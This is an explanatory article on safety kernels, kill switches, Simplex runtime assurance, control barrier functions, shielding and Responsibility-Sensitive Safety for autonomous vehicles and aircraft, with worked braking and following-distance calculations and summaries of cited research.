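# Safety kernels, kill switches and deterministic control envelopes for autonomous vehicles and air-traffic optimisation

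## What are safety kernels, kill switches and control envelopes?

Safety kernels, kill switches and control envelopes are ways to keep an automated vehicle out of danger when its driving software might be wrong. A control envelope is the set of states and commands that engineers permit, which they calculate from stated assumptions about brakes, roads, weather and other traffic. A safety kernel is software or hardware, small enough to verify thoroughly, that sits between the driving software and the brakes, steering or control surfaces. Every safety-relevant command must go through it, and it passes on only those inside the envelope. A kill switch lets a person, an authority or the system itself end automated operation.

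Safety kernels, kill switches and control envelopes matter more now that cars, aircraft and air-traffic tools rely on decisions from learned components, which are software trained on data, such as a neural network that detects obstacles. An engineer can read every number inside such a network and still find no rule that defines a pedestrian. Designers therefore often leave the learned component unverified and surround it with an independent safety layer that checks it and can change or replace its commands. This general practice is called runtime assurance, and a safety kernel is its strictest form.

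How well this works depends heavily on the vehicle, because a car in trouble can usually stop but an aircraft in flight cannot. A tool that sequences arrivals at an airport faces the same limit, since there will be aircraft in the air whatever the tool does.

### One command on its way to the brakes

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour, towards a lorry that has broken down 50 metres ahead. The learned driver has failed to detect the lorry and proposes to hold the car's speed. The kernel has its own measurement of the gap and checks the latest proposal against the envelope ten times a second. The engineers have assumed that the brakes take half a second to take effect and then slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second. The car would therefore travel 10 metres before the brakes take effect and at most 33.3 metres afterwards, so it can stop within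 43.3 metres.

At 50 metres the kernel accepts the proposal, because the car will still have 48 metres left a tenth of a second later. At 44 metres, another tenth of a second at this speed would leave 42 metres, which is too little to stop in. The kernel therefore discards the command, and a backup controller, a much simpler program that engineers have verified, applies the brakes. The car stops with about 70 centimetres to spare. The standard form of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture. The kernel doesn't need to be able to drive, because it only checks commands and the backup does the braking. A real design would need a larger margin, but the principle is the same.

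If mud covers the kernel's sensor, the kernel can no longer confirm any gap. Every command that would continue the trip then falls outside the envelope, and a stop mechanism ends the trip. In this case the system operates its own kill switch, but a passenger's stop button would have the same effect.

A stop must bring the system to a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can remain without unacceptable risk. For an automated road vehicle, this is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped condition that the vehicle seeks when it cannot continue its trip. It gets there by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. A car that stops in a live traffic lane may meet this definition and still cause problems. An aircraft has no equivalent condition until it has landed, so its backup controller must keep flying it.

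The assumption about the brakes holds on dry tarmac but not on ice. Designers deal with this partly by restricting the system to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. Outside that domain, the envelope its engineers calculated is no longer reliable.

An assurance level is the rigour of development and checking that a standard demands, and it rises with the harm a failure could cause. Work at the top level is slow and expensive, so engineers try to keep the kernel small. If they can show that nothing outside the kernel can cause the worst outcomes, they can concentrate that work on the kernel and check the rest less rigorously. Even simple equipment benefits from this approach. *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) reported that the source code for a single traffic-light controller could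 exceed 10 megabytes.

### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Engineers often describe a safety layer as deterministic, but the word has three different meanings, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion.

- **Repeatability:** the same input always produces the same output.
- **Guaranteed response time:** the output always arrives before a fixed deadline.
- **Guaranteed limit:** some bound, such as "the car never gets closer than its stopping distance", holds in every case that the stated assumptions cover.

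A trained network can easily be repeatable and still violate the guaranteed limit. Once its weights are fixed, running it amounts to a long series of multiplications and additions, so the same image gives the same answer every time, provided the hardware does the sums in the same order. But if the network misses a white lorry against a bright sky, it will miss that lorry on every replay of the recording. We also can't infer from repeatability how the network will respond to a slightly different image, and a car on the road almost never receives the same image twice.

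The reverse is also possible. A driver that chose its commands by tossing coins would be as unrepeatable as software gets, yet behind a sound kernel it would never hit the lorry. (It would be a dreadful ride.)

A safety kernel's checks must be on time as well as correct, because the envelope is calculated for moving objects. In the example above, the kernel checks every tenth of a second. If one check took three tenths, the car would travel 4 metres further than the engineers had allowed for, far more than the 70-centimetre margin.

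The guaranteed limit is the property that matters for safety, but it holds only if its assumptions are true. Suppose the same car meets the same lorry on a wet road, where the brakes can slow it by only 4 metres per second every second instead of 6. The kernel makes the same calculation correctly and starts braking at the same point, but the car hits the lorry at about 11 metres per second (25 miles an hour).

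Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who helped found the field of software safety, illustrated this point with the *Titanic* in *Building Safe Software* (Leveson, 1986). The builders designed the ship to float with up to four of its sixteen watertight compartments flooded. They assumed that no accident would flood more, since no ship had ever had more than four damaged, but the iceberg opened five. Leveson thought the assumption was defensible given what people knew at the time; the mistake was to trust it so much that nobody prepared for it to be wrong.

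### How far testing goes

Why not simply test the learned component until everyone is satisfied? The trouble is arithmetic.

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it runs that long without failing, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which the probability of doing so is 5%. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 ÷ n, which is just under 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

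Aviation authorities conventionally want failures that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion (10⁹) flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. If one failure occurred, the test would need about 4.7 billion hours in total, and any significant change to the software would arguably mean starting again.

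Engineers have known this for decades. Leveson wrote that software engineering could neither guarantee nor even measure the reliability that safety-critical systems required, and that the available figures were orders of magnitude too low. *Design for validation*, a paper for the 10th Digital Avionics Systems Conference, quotes Brian Perry, then responsible for avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, on the certification of the Airbus A320, an early airliner with computerised flight controls. Perry conceded that nobody could fully verify the absence of errors in the aircraft's software, saying "It's not satisfactory, but it's a fact of life".

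The same calculation gives a very different result for roads, because people die on roads far more often than airliners crash. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 273 million miles, the distance an automated fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the national average. A thousand cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, could drive that far in about five and a half years.

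The test is therefore feasible for a large operator, but it allows no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 430 million miles. The distance also grows as roads get safer. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives NHTSA's figure for the first half of 2026 as 1.02, which would lengthen the test to about 294 million miles. The national average is a lenient standard, since roughly 30% of the deaths involve a driver over the alcohol limit. Excluding those deaths from the 2025 rate, without adjusting the mileage, increases the distance to about 390 million miles. The average also combines rural highways with city streets, while a robotaxi fleet may drive only in cities. The most serious problem is that a fleet collects this evidence by exposing the public to the risk in question.

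A safety kernel avoids part of the problem because its developers can hope to prove things about a small program that they could never establish by test-driving a large one. They effectively have to rely on proof, because the 3-billion-hour calculation applies to the kernel too. But a kernel that is proved to follow its rules can still have the wrong rules. Leveson reported that safety engineers who studied actual mishaps blamed inadequate foresight and faulty specifications above all.

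### From the railway to the safety kernel

Railways had to solve a simple version of the problem long before computers. An electric train with one person in the cab needed protection in case that person collapsed. With a dead-man's handle, the driver has to keep hold of a handle or hold down a pedal, and the brakes come on if the pressure is released. This makes stopping the default, so the train halts if the driver falls unconscious or, in a well-designed circuit, if a wire breaks.

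Automatic trains introduced a second idea, which is closer to the modern safety layer. Railway engineers separate automatic train operation, which accelerates, coasts and brakes the train to suit the timetable, from automatic train protection, which enforces the speed limit and the point the train must not pass. London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations, already had this separation. The operation equipment can be as complex as its designers like, because the protection equipment will brake the train if it goes too fast. Protection is relatively easy on railways because a train moves in one dimension, on track that the operator controls, and signals protect it from behind once it has stopped.

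The word "kernel" comes from computer security. To stop untrustworthy programs from leaking secrets, designers of military computers in the 1970s put one small component, the security kernel, in control of all access to data. The kernel had to be simple enough to check completely, impossible to bypass and safe from tampering. Its designers assumed that an enemy had written everything else on the machine.

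In 1983, Leveson, Timothy Shimeall, Janice Stolzy and Jeffrey Thomas proposed a general design for a safety monitor. Leveson later wrote that such a monitor should detect unsafe states quickly, be independent enough of the application that a fault in one cannot disable the other, and add as little complexity as possible.

The computer scientist John Rushby then examined what a kernel could guarantee. *Kernels for Safety?* (Rushby, 1989) argues that a kernel can rigorously rule out certain faults of commission, where a system does something it should not, but that this guarantee does not extend to faults of omission, where a system fails to do something it should.

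Ammann's formal statement shows why. Let P be the safety property and let op* be the set of all possible sequences of operations, inside the kernel or outside it. The kernel enforces P if P(α) holds for every sequence α in op*, including those in which the software outside the kernel does something absurd or nothing at all. "Never show green in two conflicting directions" can hold in all of these cases, but "give the side road a green light within two minutes" fails if the controller freezes. Ammann also required that the variables in P be under the kernel's control, so a kernel that commands the lamps can guarantee which lamps it commands but not that drivers obey them.

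Ammann's traffic-light kernel, for example, keeps at least one of any two conflicting directions on red in normal operation. It also enforces a minimum yellow time and a minimum all-red pause before the next green. If it detects an error, it switches to flashing lights, its safe state. This mode has no entry conditions, so the kernel can enter it from any state.

Real traffic lights already had a separate hardware monitor outside the controller, but it applied the same weak rule to every junction in the country. It reported a fault only if the delay before a conflicting green was 2.6 seconds or less. If a traffic engineer had specified 4 seconds of yellow and 2 of red, for a total of 6 seconds, a 5-second delay would pass the hardware monitor but fail Ammann's kernel, which used the junction's own figures. Ammann still wanted both devices because the hardware monitor can catch a short circuit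 that lights two conflicting greens even when the kernel has issued correct commands.

At the University of Virginia, Kevin Wika and John Knight tried the idea on more demanding equipment. In *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, they gave the kernel control over all access to the physical devices and distinguished Rushby's idea from other designs with the same name. Those designs offered safety services that depended on the application using them properly, whereas Rushby's kernel enforces its rules whatever the application does.

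Researchers wrote 42 safety rules for a machine that steers a small magnet through a patient's brain, and 43 for a research reactor. Many are prohibitions. For example, the total X-ray dose in an operation must stay below 100 millirem, and the reactor's control rods must not withdraw faster than 1.5 millimetres per second. A kernel that controls the devices can enforce these by rejecting commands that would break them. Other rules require action, such as cutting the coil currents to zero if the magnet moves faster than 2 millimetres per second.

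The kernel can handle that second kind, even though it seems to conflict with Rushby's distinction, because it controls the current itself and can set it to zero, a safe value, without help. The reactor's regulating rod is harder to handle because the software must adjust it at least once a second according to the power output, and no single fixed command will do. A kernel that took over this duty would need its own controller. Cars and aircraft differ in much the same way, since braking a car to a halt is close to cutting the current, while keeping an aircraft aloft takes continual adjustment, like the rod.

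Knight and Wika found that the two sets of rules fell into the same twelve categories, which encouraged them to think that one kernel could be reused across many machines. Their prototype covered only the six categories closest to the devices, because they judged that the drawbacks of enforcing the rest would outweigh the benefits. *On the enforcement of software safety policies* (Wika and Knight, 1995) continued the analysis of which rules belong in the kernel.

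### KARYON and vehicles that cooperate

Cars that exchange data by radio can drive closer together than cars that rely on their own sensors, but radio messages can arrive late or not at all. KARYON, a European research project, addressed this problem. It began in October 2011 and ran for 36 months with 2.74 million euros, according to *KARYON*, the project page of Navigators, a research group in Lisbon. The usual way to make a control system safe is to fix bounds on its values and delays. *Safety Kernel for Cooperative Sensor-Based Systems* (da Costa, Craveiro and colleagues, 2013) explains that with wireless links and sensor data of varying quality, it can be impossible to find bounds that are both safe and tight enough to be useful.

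KARYON's solution was to let the vehicles cooperate at several levels of service. *A kernel-based architecture for safe cooperative vehicular functions* (Casimiro, Rufino and colleagues, 2014) describes safety rules, fixed at design time, that set the conditions under which each level is safe. While the vehicles are moving, the kernel monitors those conditions and selects the level. In a convoy, for instance, a car might follow closely while it receives fresh messages from the car in front, but after a few missed messages it would have to drop back to a distance that its own sensors can support.

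The kernel ran in a part of the system with predictable timing. Da Costa and colleagues based their implementation on partitioning, which gives each program its own memory and slots of processor time, so a program that overruns cannot use the kernel's time.

This stretches the older meaning of "kernel". Rushby's kernel controls what the application can do, while KARYON's manages the configuration in which the application runs. With KARYON's design, a lost message reduces performance somewhat but need not end the trip. The evidence for the design remained modest, since Casimiro and colleagues applied it to a demonstrator with scale-model vehicles, in conditions very different from those on a motorway.

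## How does a safety layer overrule a learned component?

KARYON's kernel selects one of several levels of service, but most safety layers make a simpler choice between two controllers. This is the Simplex architecture, the design behind the earlier example of the car and the lorry. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, one of whom was the computer scientist Lui Sha. A vehicle with a Simplex layer repeats the same cycle many times a second:

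1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The backup controller prepares a command of its own.
3. A monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's command would lead to, and checks whether the backup could still bring the vehicle to safety from there.
4. If it could, a switch passes on the learned controller's command. If not, the switch passes on the backup's command, and the backup keeps control until the vehicle is well clear of the limit.

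*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares a safety layer overruling a learned component to a driving instructor using a car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student can drive as erratically as they like, as long as the instructor can always step in.

Engineers can trust this arrangement without knowing anything about the learned controller. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains why with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a faster one. They let the fast program reorder the list, but not add, delete or alter items, and then check in one pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program overruns its time, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always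 correct, and Sha pointed out that this would remain true if a human did the fast sorting. Crenshaw (2008) described Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Driving is harder than sorting because there is no quick check that a steering command is correct. Under Sha's rule, the monitor therefore judges a command only by its consequences. It rejects any command that might take the system outside the region where the backup can stabilise it, and allows all others. Sha's example from service was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing originally developed for the 747, which by then had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope in which the older laws can fly it.

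Engineers still have to prove that faults in the learned controller cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, that both run on time, and that the backup works. They can do this without proving that the learned controller itself is correct.

### The last moment to switch

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 miles an hour) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take 0.3 seconds to take effect and then slow it at 6 m/s². The car covers 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 metres before the brakes take effect and 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres afterwards, so a switching layer must act by the time the obstacle is 23.25 metres away.

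At that distance the car is still on the road, is within the speed limit and has hit nothing. A monitor that checked only for present danger could wait until the gap was 20 metres, and the backup would then brake as hard as it could and still hit the obstacle at about 6.2 metres per second (14 miles an hour). The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at the edge of the region from which the backup can recover. As with the lorry, it must also allow for the distance the car covers between checks, which is 1.5 metres at ten checks a second.

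Engineers can calculate the recoverable region in advance or have the vehicle calculate what it needs as it drives. Musau and colleagues took the second approach with a one-tenth-scale racing car. Its computer works out every state the car could reach over a short period, given the learned controller's command and the uncertainty in the measurements. If any of those states overlaps an obstacle, the safety controller takes over. The calculation assumes that rival cars keep their speed and direction for that period, which is risky in a race.

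Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, applied Simplex to lane changes in dense traffic. They paired a driving controller trained by trial and error with a verified backup, and reported that the combination stayed safe without losing performance. They tested it in simulation, where they also chose how the other cars behaved.

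### The aviation standard

ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the pattern into an aviation standard, F3269, in 2017 and published a second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, in November 2021. The standard is mainly for uncrewed aircraft, although it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems. It uses the term "complex function" for any component that has not gone through aviation's normal assurance process, including neural networks but also, for example, computer parts from the car industry. The pilot is the unassured function in the standard's worked example, a system that prevents crashes into the ground.

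The standard surrounds the complex function with four assured parts:

| Part | What it does | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Cleans and cross-checks incoming data | Check all data for consistency; report its accuracy and delay |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the aircraft is heading out of its safe state | Watch continuously; select exactly one source of commands |
| Switch | Passes on the selected commands | Obey only the monitor; never have two sources, or none |
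| Recovery function (the backup controller) | Keeps the aircraft within its bounds | Use only assured data; have a command ready when selected |

Designers must set two limits. The outer one is the predefined bound, and if the aircraft crosses it, the arrangement has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, at which the monitor hands control to a recovery function. The gap between them must leave enough time to detect the problem, select a recovery function, start it and let it work. For the car, the predefined bound would be contact with the obstacle, and the trigger threshold would be the 23.25 metres plus a margin.

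Designers must also calculate the system's coverage, which the standard defines as the set of conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work. If a monitor works at up to 20 metres per second but the only recovery function works at up to 15, the aircraft may use the arrangement only up to 15.

The four assured parts must meet the assurance requirements that the complex function does not have to meet. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the second edition, explain that if the complex function's job would call for the highest assurance level, the parts around it need that level. ASTM intends this arrangement to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with little further approval work.

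The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It only recommends keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate and preventing frequent switching between controllers, so an aircraft could comply and still have many needless takeovers.

### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Switching is abrupt. The car above drives normally until 23.25 metres and then makes an emergency stop. A safety filter intervenes earlier and more gently by changing the learned controller's command as little as possible.

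Let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the car's speed. Define

h = d − 0.3v − v²/12.

This is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 15 metres per second it is simply d − 23.25. As long as h is at least zero, the car can stop in time. The filter keeps it there by enforcing a condition on how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −h.

A car with 10 metres to spare may use them up at no more than 10 metres per second, and a car with 1 metre to spare at no more than 1 metre per second. The spare distance therefore never falls below h(0)e^(−t), where h(0) is the spare distance at the start and t is the time in seconds. This bound approaches zero but never reaches it, so a car that starts with distance to spare always keeps some.

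To turn this into a limit on acceleration, note that the distance falls at rate v and the speed changes at rate a. Differentiating h gives

dh/dt = −v − 0.3a − (v/6)a.

Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives

a ≤ (h − v) ÷ (0.3 + v/6).

At 15 metres per second the denominator is 2.8, which gives these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Filter's limit on acceleration | Switching layer |
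|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 26.75 m | +4.2 m/s² | No action |
| 40 m | 16.75 m | +0.6 m/s² | No action |
| 38.25 m | 15 m | 0 | No action |
| 30 m | 6.75 m | −2.9 m/s² | No action |
| 23.25 m | 0 | −5.4 m/s² | Full braking, −6 m/s² |

The filter passes on the lower of the learned driver's acceleration and this limit. If the learned driver keeps outputting zero acceleration, the filter starts braking at 38.25 metres, increases the braking to about 4 m/s² as the car slows, and then eases off.

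A function like h is a control barrier function if, in every state where h is at least zero, some command within the vehicle's physical limits satisfies the condition. The function above qualifies because the required braking is greatest when h is zero, where it equals 6v/(v + 1.8), which is always less than the 6 m/s² that the brakes can deliver.

Plain distance, h = d, fails the test. Its rate of change is −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ d, which does not include acceleration. At 15 metres per second with 14 metres to go, the condition is false and no command can make it true at that instant. The monitor that waits for present danger has the same flaw, and most of the skill in designing a filter lies in finding a function that avoids it.

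The general condition is dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is zero at zero and grows with h. Engineers choose α to set how early the filter acts. If they use 2h instead of h, the car in the example can hold its speed until 30.75 metres but must then brake more sharply. When a vehicle has several controls, such as steering and brakes, the filter selects the permitted command closest to the proposed one, usually by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. The usual reference for the method is *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), by Ames, Coogan and colleagues.

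The formula assumes that the car accelerates exactly as commanded. It allows for the 0.3-second delay only by reserving some distance, so a real design would need a further margin or a better model of the brakes.

### A filter on a fighter jet

An aircraft's dynamics are far more complicated than this car's, so it is difficult to write a suitable h by hand. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the onboard computer calculates h instead. It simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, in this case a level turn of up to 180 degrees, and takes the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. It also checks that the path ends in a state that the backup can maintain indefinitely. This is essentially the check a Simplex monitor makes, but the result is a number instead of a yes or no.

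Their system then blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here β is a positive constant that the designers tune. The value of λ is close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and is 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control.

In September 2024 the system flew on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It completed fourteen tests over five flights, in which the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test, the aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both.

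Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen tests as successes, but the flights exposed weaknesses. The g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the simplified model's. When the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as λ fluctuated. The system also began intervening relatively far from the floor. Singletary runs a company that develops this technology, which is a reason to want independent tests. The unverified component on these flights was a human pilot. The mathematics is the same for a neural network, but a network might misbehave in ways a test pilot wouldn't think of.

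### Shielding

Some learned components choose from a short list of actions, such as "change lane" or "slow down", instead of producing a number. A filter cannot slightly adjust such a command. Shielding instead removes the unsafe actions from the list, and the learned component chooses from the rest.

In a simple model, a road is divided into cells, with an obstacle ahead. At each step, a planner raises the car's speed by one, holds it or lowers it by one, and the car then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. A car at speed v that slows at every step still covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells before stopping, so it is safe only if at least that many free cells lie ahead.

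A car is moving at speed 3 with six free cells ahead. Speeding up would move it four cells and leave two, but a car at speed 4 needs six to stop, so the shield removes that action. Holding speed would leave three cells, exactly what a car at speed 3 needs, so the shield allows both holding speed and slowing down. If only four cells were free, holding speed would leave one, so the shield would allow only slowing down.

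Real problems rarely have such a simple formula, so a computer works backwards from crashes. It marks every crash state, then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. This becomes difficult as the number of states grows. A hundred positions and twenty speeds make 2,000 states for one car, but adding a second car with the same range of positions and speeds raises the total to 4 million.

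### What overruling costs

As Musau and colleagues note, a safety layer can avoid ever failing to intervene by simply using the backup all the time, but the system may then do its job badly or not at all. Every practical design gives up some performance for its safety margin.

Filters intervene more mildly than switching layers but more often, and the most obvious drawback is that some of these interventions are needless. Suppose the learned driver has detected the obstacle and plans to change lanes at 30 metres. The switching layer would not intervene, but the filter would start to slow the vehicle at 38.25 metres.

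Another problem is chattering, or rapid switching between the learned driver and the backup. If the backup brakes just enough to make the car recoverable, the monitor returns control to the learned driver, which speeds up again and triggers another takeover. The usual cure is hysteresis, or returning control only once the vehicle is some way inside the limit. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that filters can chatter too, because small fluctuations near the limit can turn the constraint on and off and wear out the actuators. It adds that blending avoids abrupt jumps but is difficult to certify, since two controllers with opposite aims can partly cancel each other out. For some vehicles, a filter's optimisation problem may also take too long to solve reliably between commands.

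A weaker backup forces the switching layer to take over earlier. If the car's backup could brake at only 3 m/s², stopping would take 4.5 + 37.5 = 42 metres, so the switching layer would have to take over at 42 metres instead of 23.25. The learned driver might handle those extra 19 metres well, but the system can't leave it in control because the envelope depends on what the backup can do, however good the learned driver is.

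### Choosing among several backups

Using more than one backup controller can widen the envelope. Jäger and colleagues tested this in October 2026 work on a small delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Their backups were two versions of a simple path-following controller. The version designed for 1 metre per second had a larger certified region, and the version designed for 1.5 metres per second recovered faster. The learned controller may keep control as long as at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the robot can start with the slower backup and switch to the faster one when that becomes safe.

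The team calculated each backup's recoverable region in advance, separately for different bends in the path. This took about 100 minutes of computing for one configuration. While driving, the robot combines only the regions for the bends just ahead. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, out of 50 available in each cycle.

In simulation, the team reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per set-up. With only the slower backup available, the robot strayed at most 0.601 metres from the path before the backup took over. With only the faster one, it strayed at most 0.656 metres. With both available, it could stray up to 0.706 metres, but it never broke the 1-metre limit.

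These simulations used the same equations as the safety calculation, and the monitor looked ahead by only one cycle, or 0.05 seconds. On the real robot that was nowhere near enough. The largest deviations, across paths with three different curvatures, were:

| Look-ahead | Slower backup | Faster backup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
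| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

At the half-second setting, each backup alone kept the robot within its limit, but with the backups combined, the robot exceeded the limit when it switched directly to the faster one. Only the 0.75-second setting worked throughout. The team then used 0.6 seconds to protect a neural network on an urban track, where the robot stayed within 0.42 metres in three runs and needed about one brief takeover per run.

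The idea seems sound, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The figure of 5 to 10 centimetres of extra room comes from simulation. A longer look-ahead also makes the monitor take over earlier, which may remove much of that gain on a real robot.

### Asking again until the answer is yes

The learned component described so far proposes one command at a time, but many modern planners generate dozens of candidates or try again after a rejection. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) shows that both practices can defeat a check that looks reliable.

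Suppose the check wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals, and the planner submits ten unsafe proposals. If the errors are independent, the chance that the check admits at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After fifty unsafe proposals, it is about 92%. Ordinary retrying can create this risk even if the planner isn't designed to defeat the check. If the check either admits all the proposals or rejects them all, the risk stays at 5%. In the worst case, where the check never admits more than one of the ten, the risk reaches 50%.

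The remedy is to certify the whole set of admissible actions at once. Before considering any proposal, the layer computes a set of commands and limits the probability that the set contains any unsafe command. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst possible planner executes an unsafe proposal with exactly that probability, no matter how many times it tries. Any guarantee meant to hold for every planner must therefore limit this probability.

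The car's filter already works this way. At 30 metres it computes one limit, −2.9 m/s², and compares every proposal with it. If the distance measurement is right, no unsafe command will get through, even after a thousand attempts. A wrong measurement makes the limit wrong too, but this is a single error, whereas a separate test of each proposal would create a thousand chances for error. Shields also certify a set of actions. The vulnerable designs run a separate statistical test, such as a noisy simulation, on each proposal.

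For a whole trip, Wan and colleagues bound the probability of breaking the safety rule by

Γ + Σε + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the layer's estimate of it, Σε is the sum of the errors made in computing the admissible sets, and η is the risk left over from the design of the backup. If the set computation is deterministic and correct, Σε is zero. Otherwise, small risks accumulate over repeated checks. At ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, an error rate of one in a million per check could add up to a 3.6% risk over an hour.

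The bound does not depend on the planner, so developers can retrain or replace the planner without redoing the safety argument. This holds only if every command passes through the layer. Skipping the check whenever the planner's confidence score is high would break the guarantee, because a bad planner could always output a high score.

### When two situations look the same

Certifying a set doesn't help if the layer cannot tell what situation it is in. Suppose a car's sensors give similar readings for an empty cardboard box and a concrete block. Driving on is safe in one case and disastrous in the other. Let α be the largest acceptable probability of permitting it when the object is concrete, and β the probability of refusing it when the object is cardboard. Let δ measure how different the two sets of readings are, from 0 for identical to 1 for perfectly distinguishable. Wan and colleagues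 prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The layer permits driving over concrete with probability at most α. Its decision depends only on the readings, so it permits driving over cardboard with a probability at most δ higher. That probability is 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

If δ is 0.1 and the designers accept an α of 0.001, then β must be at least 0.899. The car will therefore refuse to drive over a harmless box at least about nine times out of ten, whatever check it runs on the same readings. The preprint is an early draft without experiments, but this result is easy to verify by hand.

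Designers can raise δ with better sensing. Perception Simplex, for example, adds a separate, simpler obstacle detector. Designers can also restrict the car to places where concrete blocks don't occur, if they can show such places exist. Otherwise the layer has to choose commands that are safe for both objects, which on a fast road may mean braking hard for a cardboard box.

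## How are a car's safe limits calculated?

The obstacles in the examples so far were stationary, but most of the things a car might hit are moving, and their drivers can brake, swerve or pull out at any moment. Engineers therefore have to make assumptions about what other road users might do before they can calculate a limit, and those assumptions often matter more than the mathematics.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

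The best-known method is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) while at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

They started from something a car cannot do. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, it has no way to stop one of them from driving into it. The only sure way to avoid this is to stay in the car park. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident, which is a weaker goal than never being in one. It borrows the idea of a duty of care from tort law, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others, and turns it into five rules:

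1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

Under rule 3, for example, a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to.

Each rule then needs a mathematical form, which *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes as a condition paired with a proper response. The car can check the condition immediately from current positions and speeds. The proper response is a way of driving that avoids a collision from any state that meets the condition. In a Simplex design, the monitor would check the condition and the backup controller would carry out the proper response.

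### The following distance

Suppose a car follows another along a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate b_max. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it might even be accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at b_min or harder. If the rear car's speed is v and the front car's is v_f, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

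or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's own stopping distance, which the rear car can subtract because the front car keeps moving while it brakes.

With both cars at 20 metres per second, ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. The car covers that distance in almost exactly two seconds, which matches the "two-second rule" that many drivers learn and that Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* compares with the formula. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

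| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The same two cars on the same road need a gap of either 22 or 40 metres, depending on how hard the engineers are willing to make the rear car brake. The last row treats every car ahead as if it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected that assumption because it would keep traffic from flowing normally, and argued that regulators should set reasonable values.

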